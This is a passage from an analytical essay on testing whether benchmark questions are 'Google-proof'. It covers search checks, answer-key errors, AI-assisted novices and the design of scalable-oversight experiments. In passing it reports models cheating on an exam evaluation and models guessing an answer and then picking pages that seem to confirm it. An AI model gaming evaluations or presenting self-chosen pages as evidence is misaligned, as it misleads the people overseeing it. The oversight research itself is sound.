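The organisers examined only the questions that went from wrong to right. Some of these will be lucky guesses. About 24% of the exam is multiple choice, with at least five options per question. If a model guesses blindly among five options both times, the chance that it is wrong without search and right with it is

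0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

On 600 such questions, the model would produce about 96 false alarms. Guessing is just as likely to produce a right answer without search and a wrong one with it, so the number of these reversals gives a rough estimate of the number of false alarms. If 150 questions go from wrong to right and 90 go from right to wrong, search probably helped on about 60. Identifying those questions requires repeated runs or a human check.

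Search can also supply part of an answer that takes expertise to complete. Another exam question gives a verse of a psalm in Hebrew and asks for its closed syllables according to recent research on a medieval pronunciation tradition. A model that finds the research can apply it to the verse. A person who can't read Hebrew would probably fail even with the right article open, so this could be an excellent question for an oversight experiment. Researchers therefore shouldn't drop every suspect question automatically. Whoever reviews these questions should try to answer them without seeing the answer key, because a page is much easier to find when you already know what it should say.

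When a model is wrong both times, the answer key may be wrong, as it may be when human validators fail. The exam's organisers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of its answers. They arranged two audits before release, each of 200 questions. The first identified types of imprecise question, such as those that depend on rounded numbers, and the organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the set. The 15.4% estimate comes from the second audit, which used a new sample. Question writers could defend their answers when an auditor disagreed. Phan and colleagues describe the auditors as expert reviewers from leading universities, but the *Nature* version describes them as students, so some of the disagreements may have been the auditors' mistakes.

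With 200 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The rate also depends on what counts as disagreement. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%, but it would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives a similar figure for physics, where 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Those 99 were not a random sample, because the selection excluded multiple-choice and simple recall questions.

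If 15.4% of the 2,500 answers are wrong, the search check is unreliable on about 385 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a useful way to find questions like these. The developers ran a model several times on each question and collected any repeated answer that differed from the official one. They dropped the question if a model then preferred the repeated answer or judged that both answers fitted. A search-equipped model may well be right if it keeps giving the same "wrong" answer and cites a good source for it.

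The answer key may also be wrong if a model's answer matches it without search but not with search. The model may share a common misconception with the question's writer until it looks up the facts.

### Questions that models answer from memory

A highly searchable question can still pass the check if the model already knows the answer. The model will then be right with or without search, so the comparison will show no benefit from searching. Models are most likely to have memorized facts that appear on many web pages, which are also the easiest facts for a person to look up. For this reason, Beam excludes questions that a model could answer without search.

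The problem was fairly small when the organisers ran their check, because they had already rejected most questions that leading models could answer. It is much larger now because the best model on Scale Labs' leaderboard scores 54.8%, apparently without search. A check repeated with that model could not flag the questions it already answers, which make up more than half of the exam, however easy the answers were to find. *LiveBrowseComp* found that models without tools answered between 20% and 62% of questions on browsing tests correctly in at least one of four tries.

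Dropping every question that a model answers without search is simple, but it can discard good questions, since the model may have reasoned its way to an answer that no non-expert could reach. *RECON* (2026), a test of how well AI agents use long records, dropped a question only if at least two models answered it correctly without the records. Three models from two developers tried 1,604 questions, with instructions to abstain if unsure, and *RECON* dropped 190 of them (11.8%).

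A better way to test search resistance is to look at the search results. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) describes a filter that submits the whole question as a query, then checks whether the supporting evidence appears in the results, using either text matching or a model that reads the extracts. This works even when a model has memorised the answer, because the filter checks whether a page contains it.

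However, that filter covers only the simplest kind of search. It also requires that a more targeted query can find each step of the solution, because the questions are meant to be solvable by searching. A patient non-expert might find the steps one at a time. Oversight researchers would want to reject such questions unless connecting the steps takes expertise.

### Questions that need a stronger search agent

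When a model fails to answer a question using search, the result applies only to that model, search tool and budget. *DR Pixel* (2026) classes a question as "not web-findable" if an agent fails to answer it within four calls to its search and page-reading tools. Four calls might cover two searches and two pages, which is less than most people would do in their first ten minutes. The label is therefore closer to the exam's rule about simple searches than to GPQA's standard.

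Whether a model finds the answer also depends on its search provider. Beam's developers had to drop some questions because the pages needed to answer them weren't in their provider's index. A validator using another search engine might have found those pages immediately.

Search agents have also improved a great deal since the exam's check. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.0% on the exam with tools. In August, OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, tested Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and a budget of 25 turns. Opus 5 scored 77.4% on the 2,158 text-only questions. If no model could match the key on the disputed 15.4%, this score would be about nine tenths of the highest possible.

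These scores don't measure how many of the exam's questions are searchable, because the models also know more and reason better than their predecessors. Some correct answers may also come from leaked copies. Anthropic first reported 53.1% but lowered the figure after better detection flagged three more cases of cheating. Still, the 2025 check used much weaker agents, so a new check would probably find searchable questions that those agents missed.

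### How model checks compare with human ones

Model checks are much cheaper than the human test. Even at a dollar a run, five runs with search and five without would cost $25,000 for 2,500 questions, about 6% of the cost of the human test. People would still have to examine the suspect questions, but that takes minutes per question, not hours.

Model checks are also easier to repeat, although a single run is unreliable. o1 was one of the models used in the exam's first check, yet it still scored 8.0% on the finished set, partly because models give different answers on different runs. If a search agent finds an answer on 30% of its attempts, one run misses it 70% of the time, but five independent runs all miss it only 17% of the time. Exact repeats may become impossible after a year or two because developers retire old models and search indexes change.

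Another weakness is bias towards the models used in the check. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) measured this kind of bias on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options, in eight random orders, and picked the right one 38% of the time. Ovcharov removed the questions Haiku got right in at least five of the eight orders. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored only 20%, but GPT-5.6 scored 52% without seeing the questions. Most of the other models gained little from the options, so the filter failed mainly against a few capable models.

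That experiment was about guessing from answer options, but the same thing could easily happen with search. Questions that one company's agent cannot answer may be easy for another that uses a different index or writes better queries. Using agents from several companies reduces the problem. Researchers should also avoid screening questions with the model that will later assist the supervisors, because this would keep the questions on which that model does badly and could make it too inaccurate to be worth consulting.

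Human panels can share blind spots too, but their failures are direct evidence about people, which is what an oversight experiment needs. Models succeed on some questions that non-experts fail, like the one about Hebrew syllables, where a non-expert couldn't use the page they found. Models can also fail where a person would succeed, for example when the answer is in a video or on a site that blocks automated visitors.

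### Combining the two

For a test that only AI models will take, it is probably enough to have a model check the questions and then have a person inspect the suspect ones. For oversight research, this process works better as a first step that removes the easiest questions before non-experts try the rest.

The savings from this first step may be modest. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 draft questions. The models flag 250, and people spend ten minutes checking each one and confirm that 200 have answers that are easy to find. Testing each of the other 800 on three non-experts, at 35 minutes per attempt, takes 1,400 hours. After adding the 42 hours of checking, the researcher saves about 310 of the 1,750 hours that a full human test would have taken, or less than a fifth. The 200 rejected questions can still be used as the solvable questions that test whether validators are making an effort.

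Testing a random sample saves far more time. If three non-experts each try the same 150 of the 800 questions, the work takes about 260 hours. Suppose 15 of those questions are each solved by at least two of the three people. The researcher can then estimate that about 10% of the 800 are searchable, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, but won't know which of the untested questions are searchable. That is acceptable for an experiment that compares average accuracy over many questions. A researcher who needs each question to be search-resistant, perhaps because the experiment uses only 40, should have people test every one.

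## What happens when non-experts may use AI

In an AI-assisted condition, non-experts get the same questions as in a web-only test but may also use chat assistants, AI search summaries or research agents. Most questions become easier, and the best models now answer some expert question sets almost perfectly. Oversight researchers also need to know whether non-experts understood the AI's answers or only copied them, because only those who understood them can supervise the AI.

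### Three ways AI makes a question easier

In the earlier example, three historians with a search engine gave wrong answers to the chemist's question about a reaction that starts at −78 °C. If a fourth historian were allowed to use AI, it could help through search, memory or translation.

An AI with search reads more pages than a person would. A research agent can go through a hundred papers on related compounds while the historian reads two, and it won't stop after ten failed searches. One of those papers may describe a reaction similar enough to answer the question.

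The AI may pick the right option from memory, without opening a web page, because its training data contained many accounts of similar reactions.

With translation, the AI restates the question in terms a layperson can look up or check. The first three historians may have failed because they didn't know which words to search for. A chatbot could explain that the product that forms fastest (the kinetic product) is not always the most stable one (the thermodynamic product). The fourth historian could then look up both terms in a student textbook and work out which option fits.

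If an agent finds the answer on an ordinary web page, a person with more time could probably have found it too, so the question was Google-proof only within the time limit. If the AI answers from memory, we don't learn whether the answer is on the web, and the non-expert is no better able to judge it than before. Translation is the most useful of the three for oversight because it gives the non-expert a way to check the answer, although the AI's explanation may be wrong.

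A researcher can test without AI whether non-experts fail a question mainly because they lack the technical vocabulary. The question's writer lists five technical terms from the solution, and new validators with only web access get the list along with the question. If many more of them succeed than earlier validators did without it, vocabulary was the main obstacle, and a chatbot would probably remove it. If they still fail, answering the question takes more than the right search terms.

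### Separating search from memory

*LiveBrowseComp* measures how much of an AI's success on browsing questions comes from memory. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four tries. Someone who asked the model each question only once would get fewer right answers, but people rarely solve these questions even with two hours of searching.

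Two models can reach similar scores even if one gains much more from search. Search tools raised MiniMax M2.5's score by 28.5 points, to 73%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4 points, from 20.4% to about 70%. A non-expert who used either model with search would see roughly the same accuracy and couldn't tell from it how much the model had looked up.

Search matters less on questions that need expertise. On Humanity's Last Exam, Seed 2.0 answered 50.2% of questions correctly in at least one of four tries without tools, and search added only eight points. Search also added less than ten points for MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.6. On such questions, most of the help a non-expert gets from a model probably comes from the model's existing knowledge and reasoning.

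#### Questions about recent facts

To keep models from answering from memory, *LiveBrowseComp* used 335 questions that each depended on a fact less than 90 days old. It excluded widely reported events, which models can pick up quickly through updates. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

With search, eleven models scored 28% to 43% on these questions and 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. Individual models scored 14 to 36 points lower on these questions. People solve about 30% of either set, so most of the models' drop is probably because memory no longer helps them.

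On questions that they couldn't answer from memory, these models were therefore about as accurate as patient people. Part of the drop may be due to the single search service that all the models used, which may cover new and obscure pages poorly. People could presumably switch search engines.

#### When the supporting pages are missing

In another experiment, the team gave six models a fixed library of documents to search for BrowseComp questions, after removing every document that supported the right answer. The models found only irrelevant pages and pages that looked relevant but weren't useful. They scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% when they answered without search. MiniMax M2.5's score dropped from 44.5% to 8%.

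The searches seem to have led the models away from answers they would otherwise have given, since a model that ignored useless results and gave its best guess should do at least as well as one with no search tool. Differences in the prompts may explain part of the fall in performance. The prompt for answering without tools asked for a "best educated guess", while the default prompt for search told models to avoid unsupported speculation.

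The team also found that more than half of the models' search queries used information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a document. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

An AI may guess an answer and then search for pages that agree with it. A non-expert who sees those pages listed as sources may assume that the AI found the answer in them. A guessed answer can still be right, and it is worth checking whether the pages support it. But the AI will have chosen the pages to fit the guess, and a non-expert will have trouble noticing what it left out.

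### How much AI helped novices in biology

Zhang's February 2026 study measured what AI adds when a person is doing the work. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology alternated between working with and without AI on the written tasks. Another 47 people, who had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python, typically did one coding task each, either with or without AI.

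Participants with AI could choose among several mid-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, an agent that searches the web. They did better than web-only participants on seven of the eight task sets.

| Task set | Novices with AI | Comparison scores |
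|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Web-only novices 5.1%; experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Web-only novices 10.4%; experts 31.0%; average model alone 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%; best model alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Best model alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Average model alone 10.7%; best model alone 21.1% |
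| One of three coding tasks | 77.8% | Web-only novices 16.7% |
| Long virology task | 53.4% | Web-only novices 58.2% |

The eighth set, World Class Biology, consists of short-answer research questions with up to six hours for each.

#### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The abstract says that novices with AI were 4.16 times "more accurate" than novices without it, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

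odds = p / (1 − p)

At 5% accuracy, roughly the overall figure for web-only novices, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, and converting back gives an accuracy of

0.219 / (1 + 0.219) ≈ 18%

Zhang reports an accuracy of "over 17%" for novices with AI, which fits an odds ratio of 4.16 and a starting accuracy of 5%. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high, not 4.16 times, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than accuracies. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy with AI of between 12% and 27%.

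An odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies when both accuracies are low, but the two differ more as accuracy rises. If AI had the same effect on the odds for GPQA's non-experts, who scored 34%, their accuracy would double to 68%. It could not quadruple, because it would exceed 100%. There is also no reason to expect the same odds ratio on GPQA.

Strict scoring also partly explains the low web-only scores. On the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests, participants had to select every true statement from a list of four to ten, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong. Someone who ticks boxes at random on a list of five gets everything right about 3% of the time, so the 5.1% on the virology test is close to guessing, just as a score in the high twenties would be on GPQA. But the advantage of AI doesn't depend on this strict scoring, since the answers from participants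 with AI also needed fewer changes to match the correct set.

#### The comparison with experts

With only the web, novices scored 17 points below experts on the virology test and 21 points below them on the pathogen test. With AI, novices scored 6 points above experts on the virology test and 10 points above them on the pathogen test.

The reversal is less impressive because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use language models, while novices could use them and had up to 90 minutes. A fair test of whether expertise still matters would give both groups AI and equal time. Experts might gain more from AI than novices because they can recognise a bad answer, or less because they already know much of what the model would provide.

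#### The exceptions

The long virology task was the only one of the eight sets on which AI made no clear difference. All participants received the key research paper at the start. Zhang suggests that they therefore had to read the literature rather than search for it, and that AI could help less with reading. If so, much of AI's advantage on the other sets came from finding the right paper. That would be good news for web-only testing, because it suggests that the main difficulty of some questions for novices is finding the right page.

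However, this result comes from only one task with 15 participants. The models sometimes refused to help, and the instructions to participants accidentally left out a required part. Either problem could have affected the result.

On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 27.8%, higher than any of the models alone. This would be an important finding for oversight if it held up, but the study used only 18 of the exam's questions, with one participant per question. A score of 27.8% would correspond to five right answers, and one fewer would have given 22%, about level with the best model. This is too little evidence to conclude that the people added anything to the AI.

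#### Why more time didn't help without AI

Participants gave their best answer every half hour, so the study shows how accuracy changed during an attempt. Scores with AI rose over time on most task sets, while scores without it stayed largely flat.

The flat scores contrast with *LiveBrowseComp*, where more time made a large difference. More time helps when a page is hard to find, but it may do little for a film graduate who has found a virology protocol and can't understand it. For questions like these, giving complete novices more time seems unlikely to make a web-only test much stricter.

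Low effort could also explain the flat scores. On the written tasks, participants earned $28 an hour regardless of their answers, and they could stop after half an hour without progress. They may also have found searching by hand pointless after doing other tasks with AI. A study that paid for right answers could separate these explanations.

#### How far the results carry

Ten people did all the written tasks, so the results may not carry over to other novices. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts. Each of the ten worked both with and without AI, so differences in general ability should mostly cancel out when the two sets of scores are compared. The questions that leaked online are a problem for the Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench results but not for the virology and pathogen results, where the advantage of AI was large.

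The models were from mid-2025 and are now well out of date. Novices using current models would almost certainly score higher, while web-only scores should change much less. The 27.7% and 41.3% are therefore best treated as minimum estimates of what novices can now achieve with AI on these two tests.

### Whether the novices could judge the answers

On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The novices would have nearly doubled their score by copying that model's answers every time. On LAB-Bench, the best model alone also scored far higher than novices with AI.

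To see what went wrong, let m be the model's accuracy, a the chance that a person keeps the model's answer when it is right, and r the chance that they reach the right answer when the model is wrong. The person's accuracy with AI is then

accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × r

Someone who always repeats the model's answer has a = 1 and r = 0, and scores exactly m. On the molecular biology test, if novices never corrected any of the model's wrong answers, they kept only 0.253/0.492, or 51%, of its right ones. If they did correct some wrong answers, they kept even fewer of the right ones.

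The true figure is probably less bad. Participants didn't know which model was best, and no single model received more than about a third of their messages, so the model they asked may often have been wrong. They also had to tick every true statement, so a person who accepted most of a right answer but changed one tick would get the question wrong. Still, these results give no evidence that novices could reliably tell good answers from bad ones.

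#### Asking for answers and checking them

Zhang's team used language models to classify what participants wrote about their work. Of the participants with AI, 80.5% asked for direct answers to key questions at least once, 76.6% asked for explanations, and 83.1% tried to verify something the AI had told them. About half were unsure what to make of the answers when they compared different models.

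Most people thus tried to check the AI's answers but did not supervise it effectively. Those who relied more on its answers tended to score higher, as one would expect if the models knew far more than the participants. This makes accuracy a poor measure of oversight, since the best strategy was to check less.

Participants most often said the AI helped most by explaining concepts, ahead of finding information, which suggests that translation was at least part of the benefit. However, participants with AI were not significantly more likely to explain an answer in their own way. According to the classifiers, AI users corrected major errors more often, and the team thinks this may account for more of the improvement than the explanations did. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 6 to 67 percentage points.

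Written explanations are also weak evidence that someone understands an answer. Responses from participants with AI averaged 92 words, compared with 41 from those without, and contained more step-by-step lists. The team concludes that many of the responses probably included text written by a model. A researcher who asks AI-assisted non-experts to justify their answers may therefore receive the model's reasoning instead of theirs.

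#### Confidence

Participants with AI were more confident at every half-hour checkpoint. They had some reason to be, since they were right more often, but both groups were far too confident. When participants said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it.

AI users were therefore better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But they also gave very high confidence ratings much more often, which can increase the number of confident mistakes. Suppose web-only participants say they are certain of 10% of their answers and AI users say they are certain of 40%. Out of 100 answers, the web-only group would then make 6.5 mistakes while certain, and the AI group 22.

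This matters because a supervisor who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to ask for help.

### How current models score

The latest scores on the three best-known question sets are much higher than anything available to the novices in 2025.

On GPQA's Diamond subset, models that anyone can download now nearly match GPT-6 Astra's score of 96%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 93.5% for Kimi K3. The PhD-level experts OpenAI recruited in 2024 scored just under 70%.

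Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are lower and depend more on the set-up. Kimi K3 scores 46.9% without tools. Vellum, which sells software for building AI applications, reports scores with tools of 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 63.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenRouter measured 77.4% for Opus 5 when it used Perplexity's search on the exam's text-only questions. The two Opus 5 scores differ by almost 14 points, so a score "with tools" is hard to interpret unless the tools are named.

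On BrowseComp, Kimi K3 scores 91.2% with search, more than three times the 29% that OpenAI's trainers scored in two hours. Some of the model's correct answers surely come from memory, and some may have leaked online, but this makes no difference to a non-expert who only wants the answer.

These figures will date quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

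### Has the label "Google-proof" expired?

The label "Google-proof" could now be considered out of date, because a person with a normal browser can get the answers from a chatbot. It could also be read as still describing what a supervisor can do unaided, which is the starting point for an oversight experiment.

#### The case that it has expired

The argument that the "Google-proof" label has expired starts from its ordinary meaning. People who hear that a question is Google-proof will assume they couldn't answer it with Google, but Google now puts model-written answers above its search results. Anyone who copies GPT-6 Astra's answers will get about 96% of the Diamond subset right. If the label is meant to guarantee that non-experts can't submit correct answers, it no longer holds, and an online chemistry exam that relied on it would be useless.

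Supporters of the "Google-proof" label can reply that it never covered AI use, since GPQA's non-expert validators were not allowed to use language models. A person who copies a chatbot's answer about a reaction at −78 °C still doesn't know why it is right. If the chemist changed the question so that the mixture stayed cold, the person would need the chatbot again.

A changed question of this kind would be a good test of what the person has learned. Suppose 90% of non-experts answer the original question correctly with AI. The researcher then takes the AI away and asks what the main product would be if the mixture were kept cold. If most of them now choose the kinetic product, they have learned enough from the AI to reason about the question. If they choose at random or repeat their earlier answer, they got little from the AI beyond the original answer, and the question still separates people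 who understand the chemistry from those who don't.

#### The case that it describes the unaided supervisor

A sandwiching experiment needs questions that the model answers better than the unaided non-expert, so on this reading a high model score doesn't count against the "Google-proof" label. If non-experts failed a question in 2023 using only the web, that result would still need confirming today because newer web pages may contain the answer, not because chatbots are available.

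This interpretation is better for oversight research, and Zhang's results support it. AI raised the novices' scores but did not clearly enable them to judge its answers, so their lack of expertise still mattered. However, the interpretation has two weaknesses.

People who supervise an AI system at work can consult a second one, perhaps an older model that they have more reason to trust. Their baseline is then what they can achieve with the trusted model. If that model were Kimi K3 and the supervised model were GPT-6 Astra, copying Kimi K3's answers would give 93.5% on Diamond, so an oversight method could gain at most 2.5 points from the stronger model. With unaided non-experts as the baseline, the gap would appear to be more than 60 points.

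Non-experts who consult a second model still have to decide which model to believe when the two disagree, and many of Zhang's participants found this hard. An experiment could concentrate on the questions where the models disagree, since non-experts have nothing to decide when the models agree.

The other weakness is that a very accurate model leaves almost nothing to supervise. By the formula above, a person does better than the model alone only if

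r / (1 − a) > m / (1 − m)

To score higher than a model that is right 75% of the time, non-experts who use it have to be more than three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to discard a right one. If the model is right 96% of the time, they have to be more than 24 times as likely. Someone who discards even 5% of that model's right answers would lose more than they could gain by fixing every wrong one. The sensible strategy is then to repeat the model's answers, so a high score doesn't measure oversight.

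#### Testing judgement directly

Accuracy can't separate a person who judges answers from one who repeats them, even with a weaker model. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time. A person who always agrees with it scores 75%. Another person keeps 90% of its right answers and fixes 30% of its wrong ones, and also scores

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%

Only the second person is doing any supervising. A researcher who reports a and r separately would see the difference at once.

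Estimating r precisely requires many wrong answers from the model. At 96% accuracy, GPT-6 Astra is marked wrong on about eight of Diamond's 198 questions, and it may be right on some of those because the questions are faulty. If a person fixed four of the eight answers, the 95% margin of error on r would be about 35 percentage points. If they fixed 50 of 100, it would be about ten.

Researchers can get more wrong answers by asking a model to argue for an incorrect option. Non-experts would see a mixture of sound and unsound arguments, without knowing which were which, and say which answers they accept. A person who accepts both kinds equally often is repeating the AI, however good their reasons sound. But errors a model makes on request may be easier to spot than its natural ones, because a model that can answer the question correctly may argue less convincingly for a wrong answer.

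Using a weaker model avoids this problem, since its mistakes are real. On GPQA, a model that is right about three times in four would give about 50 wrong answers on the Diamond subset. Humanity's Last Exam would provide more real mistakes, even with the best models. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65%, so it misses 35% of the questions. Even if those include all of the 15% with disputed answer keys, it is still wrong on about one question in five. A researcher would still have to test the exam's questions first on non-experts with web access and enough time to use it.

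## Writing, dating and renewing the claim

Because the tools change the result so much, a dataset builder should test each combination of person and tools separately and state which combination the claim covers.

### Five test conditions

| Condition | What failure supports | Use in an oversight experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, closed-book | This model can't answer from memory or reasoning | Accuracy of a supervised model without search |
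| Person, web only | Non-experts can't look the answer up unaided | Usual baseline for supervisors |
| Person, web plus AI search summaries | Someone using an ordinary browser fails | Baseline if supervisors will see summaries |
| Person with a chat assistant | Non-experts fail even with that assistant | Baseline if supervisors may consult a second model |
| Research agent alone | This agent can't find the answer within its budget | Accuracy of a supervised agent; cheap first screen |

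In an oversight experiment, the supervisors' baseline must come from the condition that matches the tools they will use. If they will work in an ordinary browser, a web-only result overstates how much help they need. Most researchers can control the browser, so web-only is usually the sensible choice.

Closed-book results are the easiest to misread, because a model's failure to recall a fact is poor evidence that a person can't look it up. On *LiveBrowseComp*, every model scored below 2% without tools, but people with a search engine solved 31% of the questions.

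The three human conditions are roughly nested, since a person with a chat assistant can still search the web. Non-experts who fail with the assistant would probably fail without it too, although a confident wrong answer from it may stop some people from searching. Failing without the assistant doesn't imply that they would fail with it, as current models' scores on GPQA's Diamond subset show.

Each human condition needs its own panel, because someone who has already spent half an hour on a question can't attempt it again as if it were new. With three validators per condition, testing all three conditions takes nine people per question.

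### A model statement

The builder of an invented set of 200 four-option chemistry questions might write:

> Non-experts with web access mostly fail these questions, as of March 2026. Twelve validators with doctorates in physics or biology tested 260 draft questions between 2 and 27 March, with three people trying each question. They worked on supervised laptops that blocked chatbots and AI search summaries but allowed all other websites. They could give up only after 30 minutes and had to stop after 60. Attempts averaged 37 minutes. The median failed attempt took 35 minutes, and the shortest, a wrong answer submitted early, took nine. Validators earned $40 an hour plus $30 per correct answer. The team decided in advance to keep a question if at least two of the three people got it wrong, and 200 passed. A new panel, one person per question, scored 28% on those 200 (95% interval 22% to 35%).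 New experts with the same tools scored 70%. A search on 30 March found no copies of the questions online. This statement expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the answers appear online.

For a table or an abstract, the builder could shorten this to "search-resistant (web only, 30–60 minutes, two of three failed, March 2026)".

The label "Google-proof" on its own omits these details and is almost impossible to refute. If someone solves a question after two hours, or with the help of an AI summary, the builder can reply that the label never covered such cases. The full statement can be tested fairly. If three new physicists each solve most of a random sample within an hour on a similar laptop, the statement is wrong or out of date.

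Published claims fall between these extremes. Phan and colleagues write that questions in Humanity's Last Exam "cannot be quickly answered via internet retrieval", which doesn't specify how quickly or by whom. *LiveBrowseComp* is much closer to a full statement, requiring that three people with only web search and 30 minutes all fail to answer. But "only web search" doesn't specify whether the annotators saw AI summaries.

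### What to disclose about the validators

The 2025 reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* is for companies that test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its requirements for human baselines fit a claim of search resistance almost unchanged:

| Topic | Minimum | Full credit also needs |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the team recruited them, and any likely bias |
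| Results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources, such as internet access | Incentives, and time actually spent on a typical question |

Under the standard, participants should be given incentives because unmotivated people score low, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of search resistance, low human scores make questions seem harder to look up than they are.

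Reporting only the time people were allowed can lead readers to badly overestimate how hard they tried, as a study of software tasks shows. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) paid skilled professionals for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. The professionals succeeded half the time on tasks about 1.5 hours long, far short of the eight hours that the time limit might suggest. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

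The measured time can also include time not spent on the task itself. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recorded attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Anyone running a search-resistance test can avoid most of this by giving validators a practice question before starting the clock.

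*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires all this information to appear in the same document as the model's results, even if it is already published elsewhere. If leaderboard maintainers followed that rule, they would be less likely to print GPQA's 34% non-expert accuracy beside scores on its Diamond subset, to which the figure doesn't apply.

The standard's human-baseline criteria don't include the test date, a failure rule or a search for leaked answers, so a dataset builder has to add these. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers part of this gap with items on held-out data, control of revisions and contamination checks.

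Full disclosure is still uncommon. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Many recommended details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

### A protocol that others can audit

1. Write the statement before testing, with blanks for the results, and give a dated copy to someone outside the team.
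2. Search for each draft online and run research agents from at least two companies on it several times. Have a person inspect whatever the agents solve.
3. Ask two experts to answer each remaining draft without seeing the key, and investigate any disagreement.
4. Give each draft to three non-experts under the stated conditions, mixed with questions that earlier validators solved by searching. Record their screens, the pages they visit and their times.
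5. Recheck the key wherever validators agree on the same wrong answer, then apply the failure rule.
6. Measure accuracy on the surviving questions with new non-experts and new experts.
7. Test a random sample in any other condition that the statement mentions.
8. Publish the statement with one row of data per attempt, giving the question number, validator number, condition, date, minutes, answer and score.

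The experts come before the non-experts because a faulty draft that reaches step 4 wastes three attempts, or almost two hours of paid work.

A reader can use the rows from step 8 to reapply the failure rule, look for suspiciously short failures and check whether one unusually good searcher accounts for most of the successes. The rows don't have to reveal the questions. If the set is private, the builder can borrow another idea from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which lets developers withhold sensitive details if they show them to an independent party who vouches for them in the report. An auditor could watch ten randomly chosen recordings to confirm that the validators searched and didn't use AI answers. Kwa and colleagues recorded screens and audio for manual review, and dropped attempts in which people used forbidden AI tools.

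### What testing costs

Testing 200 questions on three validators, at 37 minutes per attempt, takes

200 × 3 × 37 minutes = 370 hours

for one condition. That would cost about $35,000 at GPQA's rate of roughly $95 an hour, or $3,600 at the $9.60 an hour that *LiveBrowseComp*'s annotators earned. Questions that fail the test add to the bill. A builder who needs 260 drafts to end up with 200 questions pays for 481 hours.

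Running all three human conditions on the 200 questions would take 1,110 hours, less than half of the 2,529 hours that Kwa and colleagues report for their human baselines. Running the web-only condition on every question and the other two on a random 50 would reduce the total to 555 hours. The builder would still have a result for every question in the condition that oversight experiments most often need.

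#### Retesting a sample

A random 50 also works for renewing the claim later. It takes 92.5 hours with three people per question, a quarter of the full test. Suppose that non-experts with AI solve 10 of the 50, where "solve" means that at least two of the three are right. The estimate for the whole set is 20%. For a sample share p, sample size n and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives the 95% interval as

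[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.2 and n = 50, the interval runs from 11% to 33%. If the builder cares only about these 200 questions, it narrows to about 12–31%, because a quarter of them are in the sample. In that case, between 24 and 62 of the 200 are probably solvable with AI.

That is precise enough to show that a claim of "almost none" has failed, but not to show whether the set has lost an eighth of its questions or more than a quarter. Even if people solve none of the 50, up to about 6% of the set could still be solvable.

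With four-option questions, the builder must also allow for guessing. If three validators guess blindly, at least two of them will be right on about 16% of questions, or about 8 in 50, so 10 solved questions would be weak evidence of any change. The builder can check validators' reasons, or give the same 50 questions to a new web-only panel at the same time and compare the results. Questions with short open answers mostly avoid this problem.

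### When to retest

| Event | Conditions to retest |
|---|---|
| New model generation | Model alone, research agent, chat assistant, AI search summaries |
| Change in search engines | Web only, AI search summaries, agents that use the affected index |
| Publication of the answers | Every condition with web access at once; closed-book when newer models arrive |

Results that involve models can go out of date within months. When models scored under 15% on Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues thought that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Progress was slightly slower than that. The best score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard was 38.3% on 2 February 2026, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). The top score has since passed 50%.

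Web-only results remain valid when a new generation of models comes out. For the other conditions, the builder can first test the new model alone, which is cheap, and pay for a new panel of people with chat assistants only if the model's score has changed substantially.

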